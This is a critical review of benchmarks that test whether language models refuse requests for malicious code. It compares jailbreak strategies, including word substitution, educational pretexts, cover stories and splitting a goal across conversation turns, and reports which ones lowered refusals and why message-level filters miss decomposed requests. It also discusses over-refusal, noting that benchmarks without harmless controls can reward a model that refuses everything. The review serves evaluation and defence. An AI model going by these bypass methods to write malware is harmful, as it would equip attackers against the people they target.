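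Among the malware categories, the models refused phishing least often, at 13.99%, and exploitation of software flaws most often. They may refuse phishing less because the code for a fake login page looks much like the code for a real one. These rates also depend on how many of a category's prompts are code-to-code, because models refuse those less whatever the subject. In the code-to-code tasks, refusal ranged from 0% for Bash to 15.82% for Python, with Go at 4.33%. I would put little weight on these differences, since only 191 prompts cover nine languages.

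### Why models refuse less when the input is code

Chen and colleagues suggest that understanding code takes up more of a model's attention and leaves less for safety, and that long inputs make this worse. Their evidence doesn't support the claim about length. They report that 66% of the refusals in the completion task came from the shortest prompts and none from the longest. Those are shares of all refusals, so they could look like this even if length had no effect, as long as most of the prompts were short. To show an effect of length, they would need to give the refusal rate within each length group.

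Another explanation is that safety training consists mostly of conversations in natural language. Chen and colleagues note that the datasets developers commonly use for this training contain almost no malicious code. This explanation is plausible, but *RMCBench* can't test it because it compares finished models without changing their training. A direct test would be to train a copy of a model to refuse malicious code-to-code requests and see whether the gap closes.

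Intent may also be less visible in code. The text-to-code average includes Level 1, where telltale words reveal the purpose. Comparing only Level 2 with the code-to-code tasks shrinks the gap from 29 percentage points to 17. The gap is then less than four points for Llama-3-8B and Mpt-7B, but still 26 for ChatGPT-4. So visible intent seems to explain most of the gap for some models and much less for others. The comparison is rough, because malicious programs can also contain telltale names and comments.

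Finally, a model may process completion or translation as routine editing, giving little weight to what the program does. The translation results fit this idea. Nine of the 11 models refused translations less often than completions, even though a translation prompt contains the entire program and should make the intent at least as visible. However, the completion prompts also contain descriptions in words, and 20 of them contain hardly any code, so the models may have been reacting to the descriptions rather than the task.

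The tasks also differ in how much harm a model does by complying. Someone who asks for a translation already has the malware, and a typical completion adds about four lines, whereas a text-to-code request may produce a whole program. Some leniency towards code-to-code requests might therefore be reasonable, but *RMCBench* gives all of these failures to refuse the same weight.

The design can therefore show that telltale words matter, and it suggests that the task matters too. It can't separate the effect of routine editing from the effect of gaps in safety training. To do that, researchers would need to present the same malicious programs as descriptions and as code, with equally clear signs of intent, and vary the task separately.

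There is little other evidence on the gap. Young and Moody found only one other prompt set with code-to-code tasks, RedCode. In RedCode the gap was reversed, and agents rejected risky instructions more often when they were written in code than in words. So code as input doesn't always weaken refusal, and its effect may depend on whether the code makes the danger more or less obvious.

### An earlier test organised by attack stage

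Meta's first CyberSecEval sorts requests by what an attacker is trying to do, not by type of malware. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes 100 prompts for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The categories roughly follow the course of an attack, from finding a target and running code on it to avoiding detection, moving through the network and taking data out. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments, the team combined them into requests, and a Llama model reworded the requests for variety.

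Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families gave responses helpful to an attacker for 52% of the requests on average (53% in the paper's introduction and conclusion). The other 48% includes both refusals and useless answers. In a manual check of 465 responses, 94% of those the automated judges had flagged as helpful were correctly flagged, and the judges had caught 84% of all the helpful ones.

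The models declined most often when the request was about avoiding detection or running an attacker's code. They were more helpful with finding and surveying machines on a network, which administrators also do every day. These results contradict one of the paper's summary points, that models declined more often when a request could have a benign use.

Code Llama models complied more often than Llama 2 models, as CodeLlama-13B later did on *RMCBench*. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the Code Llama models were better at writing the code and may have had less safety training. Their benchmark can't separate these explanations, because it counts a model as safe if it tries to help but writes useless code.

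Bhatt and colleagues meant to test openly malicious requests, but some of their fragments present the user as a researcher or security tester. The set therefore mixes direct requests with the plausible-authority pretexts that ASTRA later used throughout. In the next release, *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that many of the test prompts could equally be read as safe or unsafe. They added harmless requests that look suspicious to measure false refusals. *RMCBench* has no such requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and Llama-2-13B may lead partly because it is too cautious.

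### What known single-turn prompts cannot show

A real attacker can try again after a refusal, but *RMCBench* records one response per prompt. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends it five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one answer that isn't a refusal. Single-turn tests also leave out follow-up questions and repairs to broken code. Neither benchmark shows whether an attacker could use the results, since Chen and colleagues didn't check that the code ran, and Bhatt and colleagues didn't test whether separate answers could be combined into a full attack.

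Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test. The *RMCBench* prompts are public, and JAWS-Bench reuses 182 of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data could help models learn to recognise malicious code, but training on it could raise a model's score without making it much better at resisting unfamiliar requests.

Contamination could also make a model look worse. The code-to-code prompts come from popular GitHub repositories, so a model may have seen the missing lines during pretraining, which would make them easier to supply. Bhatt and colleagues warn of a similar risk in their tests built from open-source code, and list the source repositories so that developers can exclude them from training.

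This makes progress hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues ran the 182 requests from Levels 1 and 2 on newer models without a jailbreak. GPT-5 produced harmful content for 32% of them, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B for 15%. ChatGPT-4 gave malicious answers to 47% of the same requests in 2024, by the counts in *RMCBench*. But the two studies used different judges and settings. Llama-3-8B, which both tested, had a rate of 51% in the earlier study and 60% in the later one. If the method alone can change a result by about ten points, it could account for much of the apparent 15-point improvement from ChatGPT-4 to GPT-5.

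The definition of success can matter even more. When Zhang and colleagues also had a judge decide whether the code did what the malicious request called for, GPT-5's rate fell from 32% to 26%. On the plain requests in MalwareBench, it fell from 32% to 4%.

Researchers could check for contamination by using the same method to write new requests from malicious code that appeared after a model's training ended. If the model refused the public prompts much more often than the new ones, it had probably learned to refuse those specific prompts. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues made that comparison, so their results don't show how much of the apparent progress would carry over to requests the models haven't seen.

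## Eleven strategies tried on 29 models

MalwareBench is better suited than *RMCBench* to comparing jailbreaks, because it combines every request with every strategy. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) hand-wrote 320 requests for malicious code and applied 11 jailbreak strategies to each, producing 3,520 prompts that they tested on 29 models.

Developers have since released newer models, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest. The patterns are more useful, but only as hypotheses to test on current models.

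### Requests and scoring

The 320 requests cover 29 types of program in six areas: downloading and spreading malware, gaining privileged access, stealing information, destroying systems, abusing computing resources and denial of service (overloading a system so that nobody can use it). *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* used five language models to sort prompts, and all five labelled every one of the 320 as a request for code, so MalwareBench's refusal rates don't include requests for explanations.

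The models come from 13 families and range from 350 million to 671 billion parameters. They include commercial models such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, general-purpose open-weight models such as Llama, and code-specialised ones such as CodeLlama and StarCoder. Each request appears in 11 versions, so differences in how often a model refuses each strategy can't be due to the subject of the requests.

A judge marks whether the model refused and rates the response's quality from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (fully realised malicious code). The rating separates malicious code that would help an attacker from useless responses that also count as failures to refuse.

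GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B served as judges, and their verdicts differed enough to change the averages. Most of the results below are refusal rates averaged over the three judges.

### Which strategies worked

The most effective strategy replaced incriminating words with harmless ones. The models refused only 31.92% of these prompts, compared with about 40% or 50% of all jailbroken prompts, depending on the judge.

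Word replacement, one of MalwareBench's six rewriting strategies, is among the simplest of the 11 because it needs no story or claim of authority. The result fits *RMCBench*, where refusals fell sharply for requests without telltale words. Results from these two separately written prompt sets suggest that models of that period relied heavily on vocabulary to recognise malicious requests.

The refusal rate may also be low because models sometimes interpret a harmlessly worded request as a harmless one and answer that. The refusal flag can't distinguish this from a successful attack, but in principle the quality level can, because a program that does something innocent shouldn't get a 4.

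If models do rely on vocabulary, adding words to a list of warning signs won't help much, since attackers can find other substitutes. A filter that examines the program a model has written could do better, because the program still has to carry out the malicious task however the request describes it. But because of the dual-use problem, the filter would probably block some legitimate security tools too.

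Different models were weak to different strategies, plausibly for at least two reasons. Developers train against the jailbreaks they know about, and those differ from one developer to another. Models also differ in ability, and a disguised request only works if the model can decipher it well enough to carry it out. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, resisted encoded requests in Wei and colleagues' tests mostly because it couldn't decode them.

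An average over 11 strategies can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. In an invented example, one model refuses half of the prompts under every strategy, while a second refuses 95% under ten strategies but only 5% under the eleventh. The second model has a much higher average refusal rate, about 87% compared with 50%, but an attacker who finds the eleventh strategy will succeed on 95% of prompts against it, compared with 50% against the first.

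MalwareBench's design allows a measure closer to what an attacker would experience, which is the share of the 320 requests for which at least one of the 11 versions produced a response at level 3 or 4. This share would measure how well a model holds up against somebody who keeps trying different strategies. It would be higher than the success rate for any single strategy, and it might rank the models differently.

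### Which models resisted

These are the refusal rates Li and colleagues report for some of the best-known models, averaged over the 11 strategies and the three judges:

| Model | Developer | Jailbroken prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 77.29% |
| CodeLlama-70B | Meta | 76.86% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 65.46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 61.25% |
| GPT-4o, "nosafe" setting | OpenAI | 54.19% |
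| Average of all models | | 49.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 33.54% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 29.82% |

o1-preview came top and DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom, though both reason at length before they answer, so reasoning alone evidently didn't make a model resistant. What the developer trained the model to reason about may matter more. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained later models to reason from a written safety policy.

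GPT-4o has two rows, and refusals were 11 percentage points higher with the normal setting than with "nosafe". Li and colleagues never explain what "nosafe" means. It could refer to an external filter, a safety instruction in the prompt or something else, so the difference can't be attributed to safety filters. Something outside the model's basic training probably affected the result, and tests of "GPT-4o" may not all test the same system.

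CodeLlama-70B's high position may partly reflect excessive caution, since MalwareBench, like *RMCBench*, has no harmless requests that would reveal it.

Two models, o1-preview and Llama-3.3-70B, refused more often with the jailbreaks than without them, as several models did with the templates in *RMCBench*. A recognisable jailbreak can apparently lead a model to refuse a request it might otherwise have answered. This fits the result for word replacement, which leaves less for a model to recognise than an elaborate template does.

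### Why the averages disagree

According to the abstract, Li and colleagues found an average refusal rate of 60.93% that fell to 39.92% with jailbreaks. Yet the average for jailbroken prompts in the full table of results is 49.65%. Most of this disagreement disappears once the figures are matched with the models and judges behind them:

| Average refusal rate | Requests | Models | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
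| 60.93% | Plain | Apparently ten, whose average comes to 60.88% | Not clear |
| 39.92% | Jailbroken | All except o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| 49.65% | Jailbroken | All | Average of three |
| 61.12% | Plain | The 12 that also took the plain requests | Not clear |
| 53.48% | Jailbroken | The same 12 | Average of three |

The abstract therefore compares ten models on plain requests with 27 models on jailbroken ones. The 17 extra models count only towards the jailbreak result, so part of the apparent fall may come from adding weaker models. Using the Llama judge alone also lowers that result by roughly nine points from the three-judge average, which would be about 49% without o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

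The fairest comparison uses the 12 models tested on both kinds of request. Their average fell from 61.12% to 53.48%, a drop of about eight points, while the abstract implies a drop of 21. The two averages may come from different judges, so the size of the drop may not be exact.

The paper's comparison of code-specialised and general-purpose models has the same weakness, because it takes its jailbroken rates from the Llama judge. Some of the fall it reports for both groups could therefore be due to the judge. The comparison covers five models of each kind and leaves out o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

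The average drop of eight points means that adding a typical published jailbreak to a request made less difference to these 12 models than the abstract suggests. Jailbreaks could still be a serious problem, because the average includes strategies that did little or backfired, and an attacker can choose the ones that work.

### The same requests on later models

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reran MalwareBench requests on ten models, including GPT-5, but didn't report refusals. The table shows the rounded percentage of requests that produced harmful content and the rounded percentage that met the stricter test of producing "working" code, which did what the malicious request called for. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged both by reading the responses, so code could count as "working" without being run.

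| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, jailbroken | Working, plain | Working, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 19 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53 | 5 | 33 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 12 | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62 | 21 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 10 | 34 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 36 | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 10 |
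| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20 | 19 | 3 | 13 |

On the first five models, which Zhang and colleagues ran on their own machines, the jailbreaks reduced harmful responses from 53% of requests to 13% on average. They suggest that generic jailbreaks can make a model's output worse, which matters more for malicious code than for other harmful text because code demands more skill. A small model may be unable to follow a disguised request well enough to produce anything useful.

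If that is right, a jailbreak could lower both a model's refusal rate and its harmful output. Li and colleagues' refusal rates would then be compatible with these results, because some of the responses that no longer count as refusals would be useless to an attacker.

For the other five models, which run on commercial services, the jailbreaks barely changed the average share of harmful responses (from 22% to 20%). But the share of responses that were harmful and contained working code rose from about 3% to 15%, and for GPT-5 it rose from 4% to 24%. Among harmful responses, the proportion with working code rose from about one in eight to nearly three in four.

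One explanation is that when these models recognise a malicious request, they give a partial answer that the judge still considers harmful. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers of this sort. When a disguise succeeds, the model would write the whole program. Another explanation is that some rewritten requests are vaguer than the originals, so a simpler program satisfies them. Giving the judge the original request in both conditions would help to separate the two explanations.

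The plain requests in *RMCBench* don't show the same pattern. Even without a jailbreak, the five commercially served models produced working code in nearly nine out of ten of their harmful responses. So the effect seems to depend on how the requests are written and may not hold for these models in general.

The comparison with Li and colleagues' results is also imperfect. Nearly all of the percentages for the jailbroken prompts are consistent with 320 prompts run three times each, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues used only a fraction of the 3,520 prompts. If so, their mix of strategies may differ from the original.

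### Whether size helps

Chen and colleagues concluded from *RMCBench* that larger models in a family resist better. Across families, MalwareBench gives little support for a simple link between size and resistance. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, refused less than half as often as CodeLlama-70B, which is about a tenth as large. But the two models come from different developers and had different safety training, so comparing models within one family is a better test of the effect of size.

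In Zhang and colleagues' results, the two Qwen families show opposite trends as model size increases. On the plain MalwareBench requests, the share of harmful responses rose from 30% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to 62% for the 32-billion-parameter version. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5, it fell from 70% to 53% between the same sizes. Both trends also appear on the plain RMCBench requests, so an unusual selection of prompts is probably not the cause.

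A different task reverses the result for Qwen2.5-Coder. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of the model safe programs and asked it to rewrite them with a named security flaw that lets an attacker interfere with a database. The 3-billion-parameter version almost never refused, and the 14-billion version always refused. The 7-billion version refused 73% of the prompts built on one collection of programs and 5% of those built on another. The instruction asked for the same flaw in both cases, so the surrounding code made a large difference to whether this version refused.

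These results don't strictly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the 14-billion version, and Carleo and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion one. The studies also used different measures. A larger model may refuse more often because it recognises more malicious requests, but also produce harmful output more often because it writes better code when it complies. It could then look safer in a study that counts refusals and more dangerous in one that counts harmful programs.

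So the claim that larger models resist better doesn't hold as a general rule. To test it properly, researchers would have to run every size in a family on the same requests and report refusals separately from the quality of the code.

### Specialised code models

*RMCBench* gave conflicting evidence on whether training a model further on code weakens its refusals. CodeLlama-70B's second place among the models listed above is another counterexample to the claim that it does. Li and colleagues compared a group of code models with a group of general ones, but those groups also differed in their developers and release dates.

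The Qwen models can be compared more closely because their developer offers general and code-specialised versions at the same sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the general model gave harmful responses to 70% of the plain MalwareBench requests and the code model to 30%. At 32 billion, the order reversed, with 53% for the general model and 62% for the code model. On *RMCBench*, however, the 32-billion code model did slightly better than the general one (60% against 64%). Specialising in code therefore had no consistent effect, even among one developer's models.

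Young and Moody describe unpublished results for 13 code-specialised models, which refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but complied much more often with matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. Yet Young and Moody argue that models should be strictest about requests for code.

That comparison includes no general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that specialisation causes the gap. Safety training that consists mostly of conversation could produce the same gap in a general-purpose model. A wide gap would still matter for testing, because a code model could look very safe on a prompt set full of questions and much less safe on one that asks only for programs.

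### CySecBench and a single pretext

*CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) is largely a set of prompts. The researchers used one language model to list 657 terms connected with cyberattacks and another to write 50 prompts about each. After removing prompts with keywords that suggested a harmless purpose, they had a model check whether the rest were malicious and reword them for clarity. This left 12,662 prompts in ten categories, from attacks on cloud services to attacks on hardware. They read 500 of these and found 29 (5.8%) that were harmless or made no sense.

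The set is much smaller as a test of malicious code generation. For *A Validated Prompt Bank*, Young and Moody removed duplicates and kept only prompts worded like requests for code, which left 1,820. Their five judges classified 695 of those, about 5% of the original set, as real requests for code. A second panel, in Young and Moody's later work, counted 702. By contrast, both panels classified all 320 of MalwareBench's requests as real requests for code.

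Wahréus and colleagues tried one main strategy on part of CySecBench. They call it prompt obfuscation, although the prompt remains readable. It presents the request as part of university teaching. Giarrusso and colleagues call this kind of strategy benign context framing, and it resembles the plausible-authority pretexts in ASTRA. The pretext is believable because security courses teach students how attacks work.

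GPT-4o-mini scored each result from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. For cybersecurity prompts, a 5 required executable code. Wahréus and colleagues also ran a more general version of the strategy on AdvBench, whose requests cover many subjects:

| Product | CySecBench: success | CySecBench: average score | AdvBench: success | AdvBench: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17.4% | 2.00 | 0.96% | 1.04 |
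| ChatGPT | 65.4% | 4.06 | 52.5% | 3.23 |
| Gemini | 88.4% | 4.77 | 50.0% | 3.18 |

The differences on CySecBench are far too large to be chance, whether the test used 1,000 prompts (as the paper's text indicates) or 500 (as the results caption indicates). But Wahréus and colleagues don't name the model versions, so readers can't tell exactly which systems the figures describe.

Many of the unsuccessful attempts on Gemini must have drawn partial answers, because they scored about 3 on average. If they had all scored 1, Gemini's overall average would have been about 4.5 instead of 4.77. Claude's unsuccessful attempts averaged about 1.4, much closer to outright refusal. Gemini's 88.4% success rate therefore understates how often it gave at least some help, while Claude's low rate mostly reflects real resistance.

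All three products did worse on CySecBench than on AdvBench. Wahréus and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that jailbreaks tailored to cybersecurity may get past safeguards more easily than general ones, but the prompts, the wording of the strategy and the demand for code all changed together. Models might also answer many CySecBench prompts without any jailbreak. The published success rates include no baseline of direct requests, so we can't tell from them how much the pretext added.

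They also infer that Claude analyses the meaning of requests more deeply, while Gemini uses simpler filtering. Success rates can't establish this, because a model trained specifically against educational pretexts would produce the same low rate as one that understands harm better.

A more elaborate version of the strategy, which also disguised some of the text and had other language models improve the answers, raised success on AdvBench to 78.5%, from ChatGPT's 52.5% with the simpler version. The higher figure may fairly measure what an attacker with several models could get, but it no longer measures one model's resistance, because a permissive model later in the chain can supply what a stricter one left out.

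Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly fewer of MalwareBench's jailbroken prompts than GPT-4o did, whereas on CySecBench Claude resisted far better than ChatGPT. The versions may not match, and a refusal rate isn't the reverse of a success rate. The strategies also differ, since more than half of MalwareBench's prompts reword the request and CySecBench's results come from one teaching pretext. Claude may have been unusually good at resisting that pretext but not jailbreaks in general. Running the pretext as a twelfth strategy on MalwareBench's 320 requests, with the same models and judges, would test this.

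## Tests that hide or divide the malicious purpose

The jailbreaks in MalwareBench and CySecBench put the whole request into one message, so a careful enough reader could find the malicious purpose. Three prompt sets from 2025 make the purpose harder or impossible to find. MOCHA spreads it over a conversation, CIRCLE mostly presents harmful tasks as routine work, and Scam2Prompt uses requests from developers who mean no harm.

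### A malicious goal split across a conversation

Decomposition works because most of a malicious program is ordinary code. The parts that read files, send data or run on a schedule also appear in legitimate software, and a user can ask for them one at a time.

To measure how well models resist this, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, started from 13 categories of malware. They are worms, Trojans, spyware, adware, rootkits, ransomware, keyloggers, backdoors, botnets, remote access tools, polymorphic viruses (which rewrite their own code to avoid detection), logic bombs (which lie dormant until a date or event triggers them) and advanced persistent threats (long-running intrusions, often by states). The team collected 387 short phrases describing variants of these, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 turned them into three sets of prompts:

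- 1,821 plain malicious requests, each in a single message
- 5,430 single-message jailbreaks, which rework the plain requests using 17 strategies such as role play, cover stories and altered spelling
- 3,601 conversations, each of which splits a malicious request into two to five messages

About half of the conversations in MOCHA also use jailbreak strategies. MOCHA therefore already includes multi-turn conversations with a disguised purpose, a combination that Young and Moody describe as missing from the field.

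MOCHA labels each message by how suspicious the conversation has become by that point, on a four-level scale from benign to malicious. Some conversations end with an openly malicious message, so MOCHA partly tests gradual escalation, which is easier to detect than a malicious purpose that stays hidden throughout.

### Refusal rates for 20 models

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on two sets of 200 prompts, one drawn from across the categories and one entirely about logic bombs. They used text matching and a language-model judge together to determine whether each response was a refusal. Even partial code or a helpful explanation counted as a failure to refuse.

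| Model family | Models tested | Mixed prompts refused | Logic-bomb prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1 | 66.0% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2 | 50.5–57.5% | 28.5–40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 38.5–39.0% | 22.5–27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 11.0–60.0% | 5.5–38.0% |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 24.5–27.5% | 16.0–21.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2 | 15.5–22.5% | 10.5–11.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 2 | 5.0–22.5% | 2.5–9.0% |
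| Mistral Large and Codestral | 2 | 6.0–7.5% | 2.5–5.0% |
| StableCode | 1 | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Developers have replaced most of these models, so the most durable result may be that all 20 refused logic bombs less often than the mixed prompts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models do worse on rarer kinds of malware. Another reason may be that code that waits for a date or event is common in legitimate software.

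Larger models refused more often in some families but not in all. Averaged over the two sets, Qwen2.5-Coder's refusal rate rose steadily from 8.3% for the smallest version to 49.0% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and the larger DeepSeek-Coder refused 15.8%, compared with 3.8% for the smaller. The three Llama models all refused between 20% and 23%, although the largest has over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

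Nine of the open-weight models were also tested on older prompt sets. All nine refused at least 94% of 36 coding requests from AdvBench, and the smallest Qwen model refused all 36, but the nine refused only 3.8% to 49.0% of MOCHA's prompts. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so these models may have learned its requests during training, and a high score on it is now weak evidence of a code model's resistance. MOCHA wasn't harder than every older set, however, as the two Llama models in this group refused an even smaller share of RMCBench's prompts.

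### How much splitting the request matters

The rates in the table combine all three kinds of prompt. Zhou and colleagues also compared single-message jailbreaks with multi-turn ones to isolate the effect of conversation. Refusal rates fell most for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, by 54.1 percentage points. GPT-4o's fell by 45.0 points and a Claude Haiku model's by 37.5.

These drops in refusal rate are too large to be chance, but they don't show which models are least resistant. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had one of the highest refusal rates overall, so its rate could drop much further than that of StableCode, which refused almost nothing in any form.

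Zhou and colleagues also didn't run any of the code, so their results don't show that an attacker could assemble the answers into a working program. Separately written parts often need changes before they fit together, so decomposition requires more skill from the attacker than a single successful jailbreak does. That difference shrinks as models get better at repairing and combining code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote every message in MOCHA's conversations in advance, so they don't adapt to the replies. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase, back up or ask for a different part. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes MHJ, a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, which comes closer to this. They average between five and six prompts each, while MOCHA's stop at five. MOCHA may therefore understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

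*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, provides better evidence that the splitting itself matters. Agents produced vulnerable code 0% to 20.4% of the time when asked directly, and 53% to 86% of the time when the same goals were divided into a series of ordinary-looking work tickets. Because the goals were the same, differences in subject can't explain the gap. The percentages don't carry over to MOCHA, however, because they measure security holes in a product, not malware.

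### Judging a whole conversation

Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 1 for apparent harm and blocks anything above 0.8. A malicious goal split into five messages that score 0.2 each will pass. Lowering the limit enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate programming. Adding the scores together would too, because a long legitimate project contains many slightly suspicious messages. Separate scores don't show how the messages fit together, which is the information the filter needs.

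According to *Beyond Single-Turn*, safety training works fairly well on each turn of a decomposed request until the last, when the answers are combined. An attacker can skip that turn by combining the answers on another machine.

A system that judges the whole conversation would need to read the earlier messages and the code the model has already written, then work out what the assembled program would do, which is much harder than classifying a sentence. It would also need much more compute if a separate classifier reread everything at each turn. With messages of equal length, a conversation of *n* turns requires reading *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages instead of *n*, so 50 turns would mean reading 1,275. A classifier based on the model's own activations, like the probe Cunningham and colleagues used, might avoid much of this extra compute because the model has to process the conversation anyway.

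Zhou and colleagues want a model to keep helping while a conversation is benign and refuse once the malicious intent becomes evident. This keeps false refusals down, but by then the attacker may already have most of the parts. Refusing earlier would protect against that but would also block honest users who need the same parts. MOCHA can't measure this trade-off because it has no harmless conversations that resemble the malicious ones. The team did test ordinary programming ability, which would expose a model that refused everything, but not one that refused too many legitimate security requests.

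Zhou and colleagues had mixed results when they gave nine models a standing instruction to reject prompts that appeared malicious and otherwise be accurate and helpful. The largest improvement was 14.2 points, and two models refused less often. The instruction tells models to judge how a prompt appears, which is what decomposition is designed to control. Training on most of MOCHA's prompts raised refusals more than the instruction did.

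Some evidence suggests that monitoring a sequence can work. *MOSAIC-Bench* cites a 2025 study by Yueh-Han and colleagues in which lightweight monitors caught about 93% of decomposition attacks on agents and image generators. As with Giarrusso and colleagues' detection test, that figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. A monitor limited to one conversation also can't catch an attacker who divides the work between several accounts or several developers' models.

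### Heavy workloads with a plausible reason

CIRCLE concerns attempts to overload the developer's computers that run a hosted code interpreter. A user needs no secret knowledge to try this with a program that uses too much processing time, memory or disk space.

Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, wrote 60 direct tasks of this kind and 60 indirect ones with the help of an OpenAI model. Each indirect task appears with 20 cover stories, such as that the user is tuning a company's systems. Of the 1,260 prompts, 1,200 therefore have a cover story, so any overall average almost entirely reflects how models respond to plausible wordings.

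Chua ran the prompts on seven models and let them execute their code. GPT-4.1, itself one of the seven, judged the outcomes:

| Model | Refused | Asked a question or offered a safer task | Incorrect code | Completed the task | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 70.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
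| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 15.8% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |

OpenAI's o4-mini refused about 14 times as often as the same company's GPT-4.1, which suggests that a model's developer is a poor guide to how it will behave. Still, o4-mini failed to refuse nearly 93% of the prompts, and it completed more of the tasks than any other model. It therefore looks like the safest of the seven models by refusals but the least safe by completed tasks. GPT-4.1 rarely refused, but it asked a question or wrote code that didn't do the job more often than o4-mini did.

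The refusal counts don't support Chua's conclusion, which Young and Moody repeat, that the plausible wordings substantially weaken models' defences. o4-mini refused 89 of the 1,200 indirect prompts (7.4%). Its overall refusal rate of 7.1% amounts to 89 or 90 refusals, so it refused at most one of the 60 direct prompts. The same calculation shows that GPT-4.1 refused none of them. A cover story seems to have made o4-mini slightly more likely to refuse, much as jailbreak templates did for some models on *RMCBench*.

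One likely reason is that the direct prompts aren't very direct. Chua describes them as explicitly malicious, but the example in the paper asks for a long, pointless calculation, with no mention of harm for a model to react to. The direct and indirect prompts also contain different tasks, so even a clear difference in results could come from the tasks rather than the wording.

Chua's other evidence is that indirect prompts timed out more often than direct ones (29.3% against 6.7%). But direct prompts led to more completed tasks (25.0% against 16.0%), and these percentages match the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, so they don't establish a general effect.

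It's also unclear how many of the completed tasks did any harm. For ethical reasons, Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of a hosted interpreter, including a cap on memory and no network connection. A program that stays within these limits may be wasteful without being an attack, and a model could reasonably run it. Timeouts are also hard to interpret, because Google stopped programs after 30 seconds and other developers didn't publish a limit. Firm resource limits are probably a better defence here than refusal, because they protect the computers even if the model complies.

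### Innocent requests that lead to scams

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a program to trade cryptocurrency. The program sent the private key to the user's wallet to a fraudulent web address, and within 30 minutes about $2,500 was gone. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, set out to discover whether this was a freak accident. (This is a different Chen from the lead researcher on *RMCBench*.)

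The test started with 28,570 pages that were still accessible from two databases of known scam sites. Three language models read the text of the pages and wrote about 265,000 programming requests that an ordinary developer might make and that the pages would seem to answer. Four models, including some that had written requests, then wrote programs in response without searching the web. Three scam detectors checked the addresses in the programs, and an address counted as malicious if any detector flagged it. On average, 4.2% of the programs contained at least one malicious address.

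Chen and colleagues then selected requests that had produced a malicious address from all four models, and members of the team checked that the requests were innocent. In the first version of the study, this gave 1,559 requests. Seven newer models inserted malicious addresses in response to between 12.7% and 43.8% of them. The revised version cut the set to 1,377 requests and gives a range of 12.9% to 47.3%:

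| Model | Malicious, of all requests | Blocked by a content filter | Malicious, of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

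Chen and colleagues emphasise that these results come from a stress test made of requests that had already fooled four models. They don't mean that a developer's risk of receiving a scam address is one in eight or higher. Even the 4.2% comes from requests based on scam pages, so the everyday rate is presumably much lower.

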